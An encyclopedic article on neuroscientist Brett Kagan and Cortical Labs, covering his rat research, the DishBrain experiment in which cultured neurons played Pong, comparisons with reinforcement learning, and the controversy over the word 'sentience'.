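# Brett Kagan, neuroscientist at Cortical Labs

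## Training, early research and the move to Cortical Labs

Brett J. Kagan is an Australian neuroscientist who joined the Melbourne company Cortical Labs in 2019 as its chief scientific officer. He is best known for an experiment, published in October 2022, in which brain cells living on a chip learned to play a simplified version of the video game Pong.

### Cultured neurons and the chips they grow on

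The techniques behind that experiment are older than the company. Biologists have long kept neurons, the brain's signalling cells, alive in vitro, meaning outside the body in laboratory dishes or on chips. For years they used neurons from mouse embryos because the methods for extracting and growing them were well established. Human neurons became a practical alternative with induced pluripotent stem cells, which are adult skin or blood cells that researchers reset so that they can grow into other cell types. In *A startup is building computer chips using human neurons*, Kahn (2020) described how Cortical Labs turned human skin cells back into stem cells, induced those to grow into neurons, and kept the neurons in a nourishing liquid on top of a chip.

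In its first year the company worked with both mouse and human neurons, and it began its Pong research with mouse neurons. It had reasons to move to human ones. Kahn noted that scientists at the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle had found differences in the proteins that coat mouse and human neurons, so the two may also differ electrically. Kagan gave a more practical reason in *Spotlight On* (2020), an interview published by Blackbird, the company's main investor. He said that stem cells made from skin are a renewable source and, in his view, avoid the ethical issues.

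Researchers exchange signals with the cells by growing them on a multielectrode array, a chip with many tiny electrodes. Neurons communicate in spikes, which are brief pulses of voltage. An electrode close to a cell can detect its spikes and pass them to a computer, which can send small pulses back to stimulate the cells. Hon Weng Chong, a doctor and software engineer who co-founded Cortical Labs, told Thought Economics in 2026 that an early form of the device was a glass dish with titanium nitride electrodes embedded in its surface, a technology that was then almost two decades old. The chip that Cortical Labs was using in 2020 had a grid of 22,000 electrodes.

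The signals the array carries have no inherent meaning, so someone has to decide which pattern of pulses will represent, for example, the position of a ball, and which cell activity will count as an answer. Chong called this translation "genuinely the hardest problem in our field".

Kagan and his colleagues use the term "synthetic biological intelligence" to mean information processing by living neurons joined to electronic hardware. The term appears in the title of a 2023 article that Kagan wrote with five co-authors in the journal *Biotechnology Advances*. Chong told Thought Economics that the company had coined the term, found it too long, and often used "biological computing" instead. He defined intelligence as "the ability to improve a metric through repeated exposure over time", which would include a dog learning a trick or a machine-learning program. On this reading, using the term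 implies that a system improves with practice, but not that it thinks or feels. Cortical Labs' website also describes biocomputing as using less energy and learning from smaller datasets, claims that need separate evidence.

### From psychology to the cells beneath it

Kagan was born in South Africa and raised in Australia. He planned to drop out of high school until a linguistics course in his final year made him curious about how people learn and understand language, as he told Fauzia (2022) in *This neuroscientist taught brain cells to play Pong*. He won a scholarship to study law and psychology together at Bond University, on Queensland's Gold Coast, and considered becoming a forensic psychologist or a lawyer in that area.

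A class in cognitive neuropsychology, which relates mental abilities to the workings of the brain, changed Kagan's plans. He told Fauzia that studying psychology was like studying a film, and "what I was really interested in was the projector".

According to the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity that publishes news on genetics and stem-cell research, Kagan holds a bachelor's degree in psychology with honours from Bond, a master's in neuroscience from the University of Queensland, and a PhD from the University of Melbourne on cell therapy for the newborn brain. The charity lists no law degree, so Kagan seems to have completed only the psychology half of the original plan.

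### Modelling stroke in newborn rats

Kagan's doctoral work concerned strokes around the time of birth, in which a baby's brain loses part of its blood supply. Such a stroke can cause lasting damage, and doctors often later diagnose cerebral palsy, a permanent disorder of movement. Premature babies are at particular risk, and more of them now survive. Few treatments exist, and researchers need animals with a similar injury to test new ones.

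The standard method, which dates from 1981, is to block an artery in a young rat and then keep the animal in low oxygen. It is technically demanding, some animals die, and the damage varies a lot between animals. Researchers also usually apply it seven to ten days after birth, when a rat's brain is roughly as developed as that of a baby born at or near full term. The brains of younger pups are closer to those of premature babies, but they resist this kind of injury.

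*Local Injection of Endothelin-1 in the Early Neonatal Rat Brain* (Wright, Chu and colleagues, 2018), on which Kagan was the third of eight authors, describes a simpler method. The researchers injected endothelin-1, which sharply constricts blood vessels, into the brains of newborn rats, starving the surrounding tissue of blood. The rats had a movement deficit that lasted into adulthood, and they lost white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect brain regions, much as premature babies with brain injuries do. The method was quick enough to use on larger groups of animals, and it offered a way to target the damage to a chosen part of the brain.

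The injured rats moved badly but did as well as healthy ones on a memory test that measures whether an animal recognises a new object. Children with this kind of injury often have trouble with thinking and learning too. In *Focal Ischemic Injury to the Early Neonatal Rat Brain*, Kagan, Ermine and colleagues (2021) used a harder test to check again whether the rats had similar problems. The paper came out when Kagan was at Cortical Labs, but the experiments were probably done during Kagan's doctoral years, because the ethics approval dates from September 2016 and the paper lists Kagan's affiliation as the Florey Institute of Neuroscience and Mental Health in Melbourne.

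The team took 24 rat pups from two litters on the day of birth. Seventeen received endothelin-1 in the frontal cortex and seven received salt water. At twelve weeks, the team tested the rats for ten days on a rotating rod that sped up over five minutes. Over the last three days, the rats given salt water stayed on for an average of 266 seconds and the injured rats for 172.

The rats took the learning test at sixteen weeks. Each rat saw two images on a touchscreen and earned a food pellet for poking the correct one with its nose. To pass, it had to choose correctly at least 85% of the time on two consecutive days, within 20 sessions. Six of the seven healthy rats passed, compared with six of the seventeen injured ones. After a wrong choice, a rat had to repeat the trial until it got the answer right. The injured rats needed about 824 repeats each, compared with 587 for the healthy rats. Kagan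 and colleagues interpreted this difference as a sign that the injured rats had difficulty learning from negative feedback.

They examined the brains at 24 weeks. On the injected side, the cortex was about 20% smaller than in the healthy rats, and the remaining tissue was less densely packed with neurons, so it had lost cells as well as shrinking. The corpus callosum, the band of fibres joining the two halves of the brain, was about 27% smaller on that side. Microglia, the brain's immune cells, were still unusually active almost six months after a single injury, and they proposed this activity as a target for treatment.

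The evidence for the model is good, but some of the finer conclusions are less secure. The comparison group was small, with seven healthy animals. The paper attributes the new finding on learning to the greater sensitivity of the touchscreen test, but the site of the injury had also changed. According to the paper, the 2018 injections damaged the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, while the later ones went into the cortex. The paper also identifies the corpus callosum as the best predictor of which rats would learn. That measure explained 19% of the variation, and in the simple correlations touchscreen performance was slightly more closely related to the volume of the cortex than to the corpus callosum.

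Kagan's PhD used rats to study therapy. The University of Melbourne's *Brett Joseph Kagan* lists a 2018 conference paper that compared two candidate treatments in a rodent model of newborn brain damage. One was neural progenitors, immature cells already on the way to becoming brain cells, and the other was stem cells from the umbilical cord. Neural progenitors might replace lost neurons, whereas researchers mostly hope that cord cells will protect the tissue that survives. The university's entry gives the paper's title but no results, so it does not show which treatment did better. In the Hudson Institute's *Neural stem cells may hold key to tackling newborn brain injury*, a researcher working on the same problem said that scientists did not fully understand how neural stem cells work, or whether a baby's immune system would reject them.

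### Posts around the PhD

The Org, a website that compiles staff profiles, has the fullest chronology of these years in its entry *Brett Kagan*. The entry also lists two earlier jobs in health training and research, held during the Bond and Queensland degrees. Its dates need some caution because it lists Kagan as a PhD candidate at the Florey from August 2014 but dates the start of the PhD itself to 2015. A short biography from the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, mentions postdoctoral work in bioinformatics and regenerative medicine but not where it took place. The table compares The Org's dates with the other evidence for each step.

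| Dates in The Org | Degree or post | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Completed 2013 | Psychology with honours, Bond University | Progress Educational Trust confirms the degree, without a date |
| 2013–2014 | Master's in neuroscience, University of Queensland | Progress Educational Trust confirms the degree, without a date |
| August 2014 – July 2018 | PhD candidate, Florey Institute | Affiliation and 2016 ethics approval in Kagan and colleagues |
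| September 2017 – October 2019 | Scientific and regulatory affairs manager, Grünbiotics (a company) | None; post and dates unconfirmed |
| January 2019 – October 2022 | Adjunct postdoctoral research fellow, Australian Regenerative Medicine Institute | Foresight Institute confirms the field only; dates unconfirmed |
| From September 2019 | Chief scientific officer, Cortical Labs | Fauzia confirms the year |

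If the dates are right, Kagan was still working at Grünbiotics and held the adjunct fellowship when the job at Cortical Labs began. Kagan also kept a link with the University of Melbourne, which described Kagan as an honorary member of its Department of Biochemistry and Pharmacology in 2025, the year Cortical Labs launched its first commercial computer.

### Chong, Kitchen and a company that sounded like a joke

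Before Cortical Labs, Chong co-founded CliniCloud, a medical-device company. He recalled in the Blackbird interview that changes to American health policy had cut off funding for the company's product, leaving him with investors' money and nothing to build. He and Andy Kitchen, a software engineer, then pursued two ideas. One was to make artificial intelligence better at handling uncertainty, such as bluffing in poker. Kitchen said this work went well technically but interested few investors. The other was to build a computer with living neurons.

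Accounts of the second idea's origin differ a little. In March 2020 Chong told Kahn that he and Kitchen had been researching it for about two years, inspired by Takuya Isomura of the RIKEN Center for Brain Science in Japan. In 2015 Isomura had shown that cultured neurons on an electrode grid could learn to pick out one signal from a mixture, as a listener picks out one voice at a noisy party. Chong also credits work in Japan in KrASIA's *Neuron-based computer chips*. Speaking to Thought Economics in 2026, however, he said he entered the field in 2019. After reading a paper in which Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, urged AI researchers to return to neuroscience, he went to the University of Melbourne to ask its neuroscientists what excited them, and they showed him the electrode array. Both influences may well be real, but the 2020 account is probably more reliable on the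 timing because Chong gave it within a year of the founding.

Chong and Kitchen wanted to create artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can do almost any task at least as well as a person, and they reasoned that human neurons were the only material known to produce general intelligence. They also hoped to save energy. Kahn cited an estimate that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, drew a megawatt while playing, compared with about 20 watts for a human brain. The comparison is loose because it leaves out the equipment that keeps a dish of neurons alive.

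Chong and Kitchen formally founded the company in June 2019. Blackbird's *Investment Notes* (2020) put the firm's seed investment at $1 million; Kahn's figure of about $610,000 is presumably the same sum in American dollars. The founders knew computing and needed someone who could grow brain cells. Kitchen told Blackbird that many of Australia's machine-learning engineers had moved abroad, while accomplished neuroscientists with doctorates were available and cost less.

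Kagan had a doctorate in cell therapy, which fitted that need, but he did not take the proposal seriously at first. He believed nobody would pay for work so far out and "thought this [was] a very funny joke," he told Fauzia, but he joined anyway. By April 2020, Melbourne was under pandemic restrictions and most of the staff were working from home, while Kagan went in to feed the neurons. Chong had learned basic laboratory maintenance in case Kagan fell ill. Kagan told Blackbird that the idea was "not completely novel" and that the researcher Steve Potter had done such work before. He thought Cortical Labs would add more scientific rigour and an explanation from a basic principle.

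Earlier and later sources differ on whether Kagan was a founder. Kahn and Blackbird in 2020, and Fauzia in 2022, name only Chong and Kitchen. An undated page by the investor Blackbird, *Cortical Labs*, includes Kagan in the "founding team" of five but gives the title of founder only to Chong and Kitchen. The company's own site, on an undated page advertising the computer launched in 2025, names four leaders, including Chong as founder and chief executive and Kagan as chief scientific officer, but not Kitchen. On 31 October 2026, Nield (2026), in *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells*, called Kagan "the co-founder and CEO of Cortical Labs". The earlier sources are better evidence for what happened in 2019. They describe a company that Chong and Kitchen had already started when Kagan arrived, about three months after its formal founding if The Org's date is correct.

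## The DishBrain experiment and the scientists behind it

Kagan's Pong experiment used a one-player version of the game in which a paddle has to meet a moving ball. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, published in *Neuron*, named the system DishBrain and reported that both mouse and human neurons got better at the game within a 20-minute session. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) objected to the use of "sentience" in the DishBrain paper's title.

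### Earlier experiments and the DishBrain team

DishBrain belongs to a line of research that goes back to the 1990s. Early studies showed that electrical stimulation changes how cultured networks respond. Researchers then built closed loops, in which the cells' activity affects the stimulation they receive next. In 2008 Douglas Bakkum, Zenas Chao and Steve Potter used patterned stimulation to shape the behaviour of a cultured network that controlled a simulated body. Other groups connected closed loops to robots, according to *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025). Isomura's 2015 experiment, which inspired Chong and Kitchen, did not use a closed loop.

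Kagan and colleagues describe their experiment as the first to establish goal-directed behaviour in vitro. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2008 work by Bakkum's group, whose title includes the phrase "a goal-directed learning task". DishBrain did add a standard game, human as well as mouse cells, and a broad set of controls. It also read output from the same regions in every culture, so the cells had to adapt to the layout, whereas Bakkum's group had chosen the regions for each culture after scanning its activity.

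The idea of using unpredictable feedback came from the theory of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London and the paper's last author. According to the paper's contribution statement, Friston, Kagan, Kitchen and Adeel Razi, a neuroscientist at Monash University in Melbourne, conceived the work. Kagan and Kitchen developed the methods and the software. Kagan also did the initial analysis, wrote the first draft and supervised the project. Forough Habibollahi and Moein Khajehnejad extended the analysis, and Nhi Tran, Bradyn Parker and Ben Rollo worked with Kagan on the cell cultures. Friston and Razi helped edit the paper, but neither is credited with analysing the data. Chong is not among the ten authors.

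Kagan and Kitchen declared shares in Cortical Labs and an interest in related patents. Habibollahi and Khajehnejad had received funding from the company.

### From ball to cells to paddle

The mouse neurons came from the cortex (the brain's outer layer) of embryos about two weeks old. The human neurons came from induced pluripotent stem cells made from the skin cells of newborn donors. Mouse cultures were ready after about ten days on the chip, while most human ones needed around eleven weeks. Each chip held a single layer of roughly 800,000 mouse cells or a million human cells. Its multielectrode array had 26,400 electrodes, and the system could record from 1,024 of them at a time.

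Eight electrodes in a "sensory" region signaled the ball's position with pulses. Which electrode pulsed showed how far the ball was above or below the paddle, and the pulse rate showed how close it was, rising from 4 pulses a second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle's side. The software counted spikes in separate "motor" regions and moved the paddle up when one set of regions was more active and down when the other was.

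A single rally might go like this:

1. The ball starts at the far wall, well above the paddle. The computer sends 75-millivolt pulses to the electrode for that position, four times a second.
2. The pulses make nearby neurons fire, and activity spreads through the network. Every 10 milliseconds the software compares the motor regions. If the "up" regions are more active, the paddle rises.
3. The ball is now closer to level with the paddle, so the computer switches to a different electrode. By the time the ball is halfway across, the rate has reached 22 pulses a second.
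4. If the paddle meets the ball, all eight electrodes pulse together at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. This signal is the same every time. The ball bounces away and the rally continues.
5. If the paddle misses, the cells receive 150-millivolt pulses at random electrodes and random moments for four seconds, at a rate of five a second. Four seconds without stimulation follow, and then a new ball sets off in a random direction.

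The cells receive pulses, not a picture of the game, and produce spikes. Pong exists only in the software that links the pulses and spikes.

This arrangement could produce false successes if the electrodes picked up the computer's own pulses and the software counted them as spikes. The team suspected this fault when chips without a working culture seemed to play better than they should in pilot tests. The team's first filter was unreliable. In the main study, the software ignored all motor readings whenever it sent a pulse. The team also split the motor regions into several patches so that current spreading from the sensory electrodes would not by itself steer the paddle towards the ball.

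### Why a miss leads to noise

A dish of neurons has no hunger or other obvious motive, so the experimenters needed another reason for its activity to change. They took one from Friston's free energy principle, the theory that living systems act and adapt to keep their sensory input predictable.

The theory defines the "surprise" of a sensory input s as −ln p(s), the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a system's internal model assigns to that input. An input with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of about 4.6.

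Calculating surprise directly would mean considering every possible cause of an input, which is usually impractical. Friston's theory therefore uses a quantity called variational free energy:

F = −ln p(s) + D

Here D is the gap between the system's current guess about what caused the input and the best guess its model allows. D is never negative, so free energy is an upper bound on surprise, and a system that keeps free energy low also keeps surprise low. It can keep free energy low by improving its guesses and its model, or by acting so that it receives more predictable input.

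The network can gain little from trying to predict random pulses, because earlier pulses carry no information about where or when the next one will arrive. But it can avoid them by producing activity that puts the paddle in the ball's path. If the theory is right, firing patterns that lead to misses should therefore give way to patterns that lead to hits, without any reward in the usual sense.

### What the cultures did

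The main study covered 399 sessions. The team compared the average rally length (the number of hits before a miss) in the first five minutes of play with that in the remaining fifteen.

| Group | Sessions | What moved the paddle | Longer rallies later in the session? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons | 101, from 9 cultures | Neurons receiving ball signals and feedback | Yes |
| Human neurons | 138, from 11 cultures | Neurons receiving ball signals and feedback | Yes |
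| Rest | 42, from 20 cultures | Neurons receiving no stimulation | No |
| No cells | 80, from 6 chips | Electrode readings from liquid alone | No |
| Simulation | 38, from 3 random seeds | Random noise generated by a computer | No |

In the later period, both kinds of neuron had longer rallies than every control group. They also missed the opening ball less often than at first. Kidney cells, which do not fire as neurons do, showed no learning. The simulated paddle moved more than any other but did no better than the other controls, so extra movement alone does not explain the improvement.

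Human neurons ended slightly ahead of mouse neurons. Kagan and colleagues present this as preliminary evidence that human neurons process information better, but the comparison is weak support for that claim. The human and mouse cultures also differed in age and preparation, and the team did not check whether they contained the same mix of cell types. The human cultures started out performing worse than the mouse cultures and two of the control groups, which made their improvement look larger. The paper is also inconsistent about rallies of more than three hits. According to the main text, the human neurons outperformed only the simulation, but according to a figure caption, they outperformed all three controls.

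A second study, of 486 sessions, varied the feedback. One group of cultures received the usual feedback. For another, the team replaced the random pulses with silence and removed the signal after a hit. A third group received the ball signals but no feedback, and after a miss the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved significantly during a session, so information about the ball was not enough by itself to produce that improvement. The cultures given silence still outperformed the group without feedback in the later period.

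These controls make a simple artefact unlikely, but the statistics probably overstate the certainty. The team seems to have calculated the very small p-values as if each session were independent, although 138 sessions with human cells came from only 11 cultures. The team did not randomise the experiments, and the people running them knew which condition they were testing.

### A small improvement

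The main text of the 2022 paper gives statistical tests but no average rally lengths. However, *Critical dynamics arise during structured information presentation* (Habibollahi, Kagan and colleagues, 2023), a later study of the same system, reports the ratio of hits to misses in a larger set of recordings. The last column below shows each ratio as an approximate share of balls returned.

| Condition | Hits per miss | Balls returned |
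|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.749 | 43% |
| Ball signals, no feedback | 0.787 | 44% |
| Silence after a miss | 0.868 | 46% |
| Random pulses after a miss | 0.898 | 47% |

The hit-to-miss ratio was thus about 20% higher with full feedback than at rest, which meant returning roughly four more balls in every hundred. These are averages over whole sessions, so they do not show how much a culture improved between early and late play. The cultures still missed more than half the balls, while a competent player would return almost all of them.

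Kagan and colleagues also found no reliable improvement from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to relearn the task in each session. The researchers thought this unsurprising, since cortical cells do not specialise in long-term memory.

### Whether the result tests Friston's theory

The result is consistent with the free energy principle but is not a strong test of it. The signals after a hit and a miss differed in voltage, rate and duration as well as in predictability, and any of these differences could have affected learning. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the fast, regular pulses after a hit might stabilise the connections between neurons and that the random pulses might disrupt them. If so, known rules for how connections strengthen and weaken could produce the same behaviour. A stronger test would match the two signals in everything but predictability.

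The results with silence are also hard to reconcile with a simple version of the theory. Silence is highly predictable, so the cells should have little reason to avoid a miss. Kagan and his colleagues suggest that missing is still less predictable than hitting, because the next ball starts in a random direction. This is plausible, but they offer it as one interpretation.

Kagan and his colleagues also looked for surprise in the cells' activity, using entropy, a measure of how variable the firing was, as a stand-in. As they had predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after the random pulses. But when adjusted for the number of spikes, entropy was even higher after silence, which led to less learning than the pulses did. This kind of entropy describes the cells' output and does not directly measure how improbable the input was under an internal model. They call their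 findings on the theory supportive but "not conclusive", which seems right.

### Network activity during play

The 2023 study tested whether playing the game moved the cultures towards a "critical" state. In this state, each active neuron triggers activity in about one other on average, so activity neither dies out nor grows out of control. Some neuroscientists think that brains process information best near this point, but the critical state is hard to study in a whole brain, where every region receives input from others.

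Habibollahi, who led the study, and her co-authors first analysed 308 sessions from 14 cultures. They used three measures of criticality, including the branching ratio, which compares the number of neurons active at one moment with the number active just before. A ratio of 1 is critical. In the wider set of recordings that also gave the scores above, the ratio averaged 0.914 at rest and 0.956 during play with full feedback. The other two measures moved in the same direction. A computer program using all three measures could tell play from rest with 92% accuracy, compared with 62% for always answering "play".

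That accuracy is weaker evidence about learning than it sounds, because cultures at rest received no stimulation, so the program may largely have been separating stimulated cells from unstimulated ones. Cultures that received ball signals without feedback also moved closer to criticality, with a branching ratio of 0.960, but they did not play significantly better than cultures at rest. Among individual sessions, the branching ratio explained only about 6% of the variation in performance. Habibollahi and colleagues concluded that structured input can bring a network near the critical state, but learning also requires feedback.

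### A race against deep reinforcement learning

Kagan's group also compared how quickly the cultures and software learned. In deep reinforcement learning, an artificial neural network tries actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. Such programs can master Pong but usually need a lot of practice. *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency*, a 2024 preprint by Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues, compared three well-known algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) with 174 sessions of human neurons and 110 of mouse neurons. The 2025 journal version combines this comparison with an analysis of how links between different parts of the cultures changed during play.

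A culture played about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, so the researchers gave each algorithm 70. They trained 150 networks per algorithm and tried three kinds of input: an image of the game, the coordinates of the ball and paddle, and a coarse code for the ball's position that resembled the input the cells received through eight electrodes. Whichever input the algorithms received, the cultures averaged longer rallies than every algorithm in the last 15 minutes, and only the cultures' rallies lengthened significantly.

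The comparison was fair in some ways. Both sides had the same number of rallies, and the coarse input removed the objection that the algorithms had too much information to process. The researchers also tried different settings for the algorithms, but the outcome was the same.

Other features favoured the cells:

- **The amount of practice.** These algorithms learn slowly by design, and 70 rallies barely gave them time to start. A culture could beat them by playing only a little better than chance.
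- **The inputs.** With coordinates, the algorithms received the change between two successive frames, which on its own does not reveal where the ball is. The coarse code left out the paddle's position, whereas the cells' signals showed where the ball was relative to the paddle.
- **The networks.** For both of these simpler inputs, the researchers used networks with no hidden layers, which limits what a program can learn.
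- **The choice of rivals.** They did not test newer methods designed to learn from less practice. They did try a program based on Friston's ideas, and it learned faster than the standard algorithms, so quick learning may not require living cells.

With the coarse input, A2C produced more long rallies than the human neurons in the last 15 minutes. The human neurons improved the most relative to their early performance, but again partly because they started poorly.

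Khajehnejad and colleagues report that all three algorithms overtook the cultures when given image input and tens of thousands of rallies. The cultures would have needed about 48 hours of continuous play to complete even 10,000 rallies. They could not have practised for that long, because the cells in the pilot tests for the 2022 paper did not tolerate sessions longer than an hour and a half.

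## The dispute over "sentience" and Kagan's work on ethics

The word "sentience" appears in the title of the DishBrain paper but not in the abstract, and Kagan and colleagues define it only in the introduction. There they propose that the cultures count as sentient because they are "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. The quoted phrase comes from a 2020 article by Friston and two co-authors. By this definition, a culture is sentient if outside signals alter its activity and it adapts to them, whether or not it feels anything.

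Browning and Birch (2022), in *Animal sentience*, give two common meanings of "sentience": the capacity for any subjective experience, and the narrower capacity for experiences that are good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. According to *What the functions of consciousness are* (2025), the simplest definition is the ability to respond to stimuli, but most people who use the word mean feelings, which measuring responses cannot demonstrate.

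In the same introduction, Kagan and his co-authors depart from the simple definition and list two requirements for "sentient behavior" that are much stricter. A system must learn how the world affects it and how it affects the world, and it must infer from its input when to act and what its actions will do. A culture can respond to a pulse without inferring anything about a ball, and the claim that DishBrain's cells made such inferences rests on Friston's theory, which the experiment did not strongly test.

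### The exchange in *Neuron*

Some scientists played down the result as soon as the paper came out on 12 October 2022. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones told the Science Media Centre, a British press office, that the work was "super cool" but that the dishes showed "simple" circuit responses, not science-fiction intelligence. The NESS (2022), an American sceptics' blog, doubted that the cells were really playing Pong and called the title's claim of sentience "far more misleading".

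The formal objection followed in *Neuron* on 1 March 2023, in a letter with thirty authors from universities and institutes in North America and Europe. Fuat Balci is listed first only because the names are in alphabetical order. According to the letter's declaration of interests, Ilya Monosov of Washington University in St. Louis and Emmanuel Procyk of the University of Lyon wrote it, and the other 28 commented on drafts and signed it.

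Balci and colleagues challenged the paper's central claim, that a single layer of neurons can "display intelligent and sentient behavior", and defended the negative reaction among scientists as legitimate. According to the Ethics Blog (2023), published by Uppsala University's Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics, they also thought the paper's terms misrepresented its findings and that its authors had oversold the work's relevance to medicine and society. They argued that news media tend to repeat claims from abstracts and statements of significance, and that scientists then amplify those claims in interviews, which damages the credibility of science.

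The critics are right about sentience in the ordinary sense. Longer rallies show that feedback changed how the cells fired, but the study had no measure of experience, which the team would have needed to show that the cells felt something. Calling the cells "intelligent" is easier to defend, since many definitions of intelligence require only that a system gets better at reaching a goal.

Kagan and his nine co-authors on the original paper replied in the same issue with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023). They called the letter polemical and denied any wish to stir up controversy. They wrote that they had meant the word to be "deflationary", in keeping with other work on the free energy principle. That literature gives narrow mathematical meanings to everyday words such as "surprise" and "belief". A belief is a probability distribution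 that a system updates as evidence arrives. They also pointed out that researchers had counted at least 71 definitions of intelligence, many of which fit their own use.

In their reply, Kagan and colleagues conceded some smaller points. They accepted that their introduction had left out earlier studies the critics named, citing lack of space. They also agreed that definitions matter and that misunderstandings should not drive ethical debate. They did not accept that they had oversold the work. They wrote that they had claimed no cures, had briefed experienced science reporters, and had presented complex applications as a matter for future research.

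The public record only partly fits that defence. In the media release, Science in Public's *Human brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong* (2022), Kagan spoke cautiously of "something that resembles intelligence". But according to the subheading, living neurons "show more about how a brain works than AI ever will", which no experiment could establish. The paper itself suggested that synthetic biological intelligence "could herald a paradigm shift" in research.

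### Whether the definition was enough

The definition in the introduction shows that Kagan and his co-authors were not claiming to have found feelings in a dish, as they had been accused of doing. It is much less helpful to people who saw only the title, the abstract or a news story, and they were the readers the critics had in mind.

The order of events also weakens the defence. The 2021 preprint already had "sentience" in its title, but by the authors' own account, they clearly defined the word only in the peer-reviewed version, after readers had commented on the preprint. Kagan also knew how people would take the word. In March 2022, more than six months before the *Neuron* paper, Kagan, Duc and colleagues (2022) criticised a group of ethicists in *Neurons Embodied in a Virtual World* for treating "sentient" and "conscious" as the same thing. They acknowledged that the two words are interchangeable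 in everyday speech, and warned that confusing them could lead to "the wrong ethical conclusion".

In their reply, Kagan and colleagues cited a sentiment analysis in which fewer than 9% of responses to their work were negative. They did not explain how they did the analysis, and people can approve of work they misunderstand. Some of the negative responses concerned the creation of "zombies", which suggests that at least a few people had badly misread the claim.

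The neuroethics specialists Karen Rommelfanger, Khara Ramos and Arleen Salles wrote a third letter. According to The Ethics Blog, they doubted that a technical term can keep its technical meaning once it reaches a public that already uses the word differently, and they asked whether scientists can responsibly treat their peers as their only audience. The blog's author, Josepine Fernow, also worried that neuroscience may still change what people understand by sentience, so it may be too early to fix a technical meaning.

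The paper's title could have kept "learn" and omitted "exhibit sentience" without losing anything the experiment showed.

### The search for a shared vocabulary

In the reply, Kagan and his co-authors proposed that papers include glossaries until the field agreed on standard terms. But a year later, in *Towards a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems*, Kagan, Mahlis and colleagues (2024) argued that a glossary in every paper would place "an onerous burden on the readers", especially non-experts. The seventeen authors came from fields including psychiatry, bioethics, robotics and toxicology, and invited other researchers to help write a common guide for work on both biological and silicon systems.

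They suggested that authors mark each contested term as either "empirical" or "nominally qualitative". An empirical term names something researchers can measure, such as "learning", which shows up as a change in behaviour over time. "Phenomenal consciousness", the felt side of experience, is nominally qualitative because nobody has a robust measure of it. If the DishBrain paper had used such a label, readers who saw it would have known which kind of sentience the paper meant.

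To agree on definitions, Kagan and colleagues planned to use a version of the Delphi method, a way of drawing a common view from experts who answer anonymously. The process has four steps:

1. Large language models such as GPT-4 Turbo survey existing definitions and draft a starting point.
2. Participants answer open-ended questions about the terms.
3. The organisers group the answers and send back summaries, and participants revise their views over several rounds.
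4. If a term still divides the group, a weighted majority vote settles it.

Anonymity should make it harder for famous participants to dominate, but the plan has weak points. The authors hoped that a language model would offer a start "unbiased by any single human perspective", but a model trained on published texts will tend to reproduce their most common usage. They did not say how they would weight the votes. A vote can also standardise a word within a field without changing what it means to everyone else, which was the main difficulty with "sentience".

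Kagan's usage changed, although he did not withdraw the original claim. The review *The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues, 2023) describes the Pong result as "adaptive goal-directed learning". It puts "conscious" and "intelligence" in quotation marks and lists "sentience" among the most troublesome terms. It also gives more space to earlier closed-loop experiments, including those of Bakkum's group, though it describes the early evidence for goal-directed learning as limited. The titles of the later DishBrain studies, on criticality and on learning speed, do not use the word "sentience".

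### Testing a dish for consciousness

Kagan has consistently held that responding to a stimulus, or even learning from it, does not prove consciousness. His main example is blindsight, in which damage to the brain's visual areas leaves people unable to see consciously in part of their visual field. Some can still act on what is there, though they report seeing nothing. Kagan and colleagues take this as a case of sentience, as they define it, without consciousness.

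Blindsight shows that a person can respond to a visual stimulus without consciously seeing it, but it gives little help in deciding whether neurons in a dish have experiences. Researchers recognise blindsight by comparing patients' behaviour with what they report seeing, and a cell culture cannot report anything. The patients are also conscious people who lack one kind of experience, so the condition does not show that a whole system can learn without having any conscious experience.

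A test would therefore have to rely on the cells' activity. One candidate is the perturbational complexity index, which doctors have studied in unresponsive patients. They stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record how activity spreads between regions. The score is high if the pattern is complex, meaning it is hard to compress into a shorter description. In humans, high scores tend to go with consciousness.

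Tsutomu Sawai and colleagues had proposed this index for brain organoids, which are small three-dimensional pieces of neural tissue grown from stem cells. Kagan and his co-authors objected that in a dish it would measure only how well the cells are connected. They argued that disturbing an ants' nest might make the ants' movements more complex in the same mathematical sense, but nobody would conclude that the nest was conscious. Sawai later co-wrote the 2023 review with Kagan, which repeats the objection.

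The review raises the same problem with neural criticality, the balanced state that DishBrain cultures approached during play. Some researchers have proposed criticality as a sign of consciousness in humans, but systems that nobody considers conscious can meet similar mathematical criteria.

Sawai's group had also drawn on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system combines information into a unified whole. Kagan and colleagues replied that the theory also concerns how a system's activity comes to match the structure of its environment, and that isolated organoids have no such experience. Kagan's DishBrain system does give cells an environment, though a very simple one, so the argument applies less well to its game-playing cultures than to isolated organoids.

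The better reason to doubt that DishBrain was conscious is its simplicity. The 2022 commentary compares the flat cultures to hydrozoans, a group of simple aquatic animals that includes hydras, and the most complex organoids to arthropods such as insects. Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, gives an anatomical reason to doubt that current organoids are sentient. They have no working brainstem, and people generally agree that a brain-dead human is not sentient. DishBrain's layer of cortical cells had no brainstem either.

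### Precaution and the capacity to suffer

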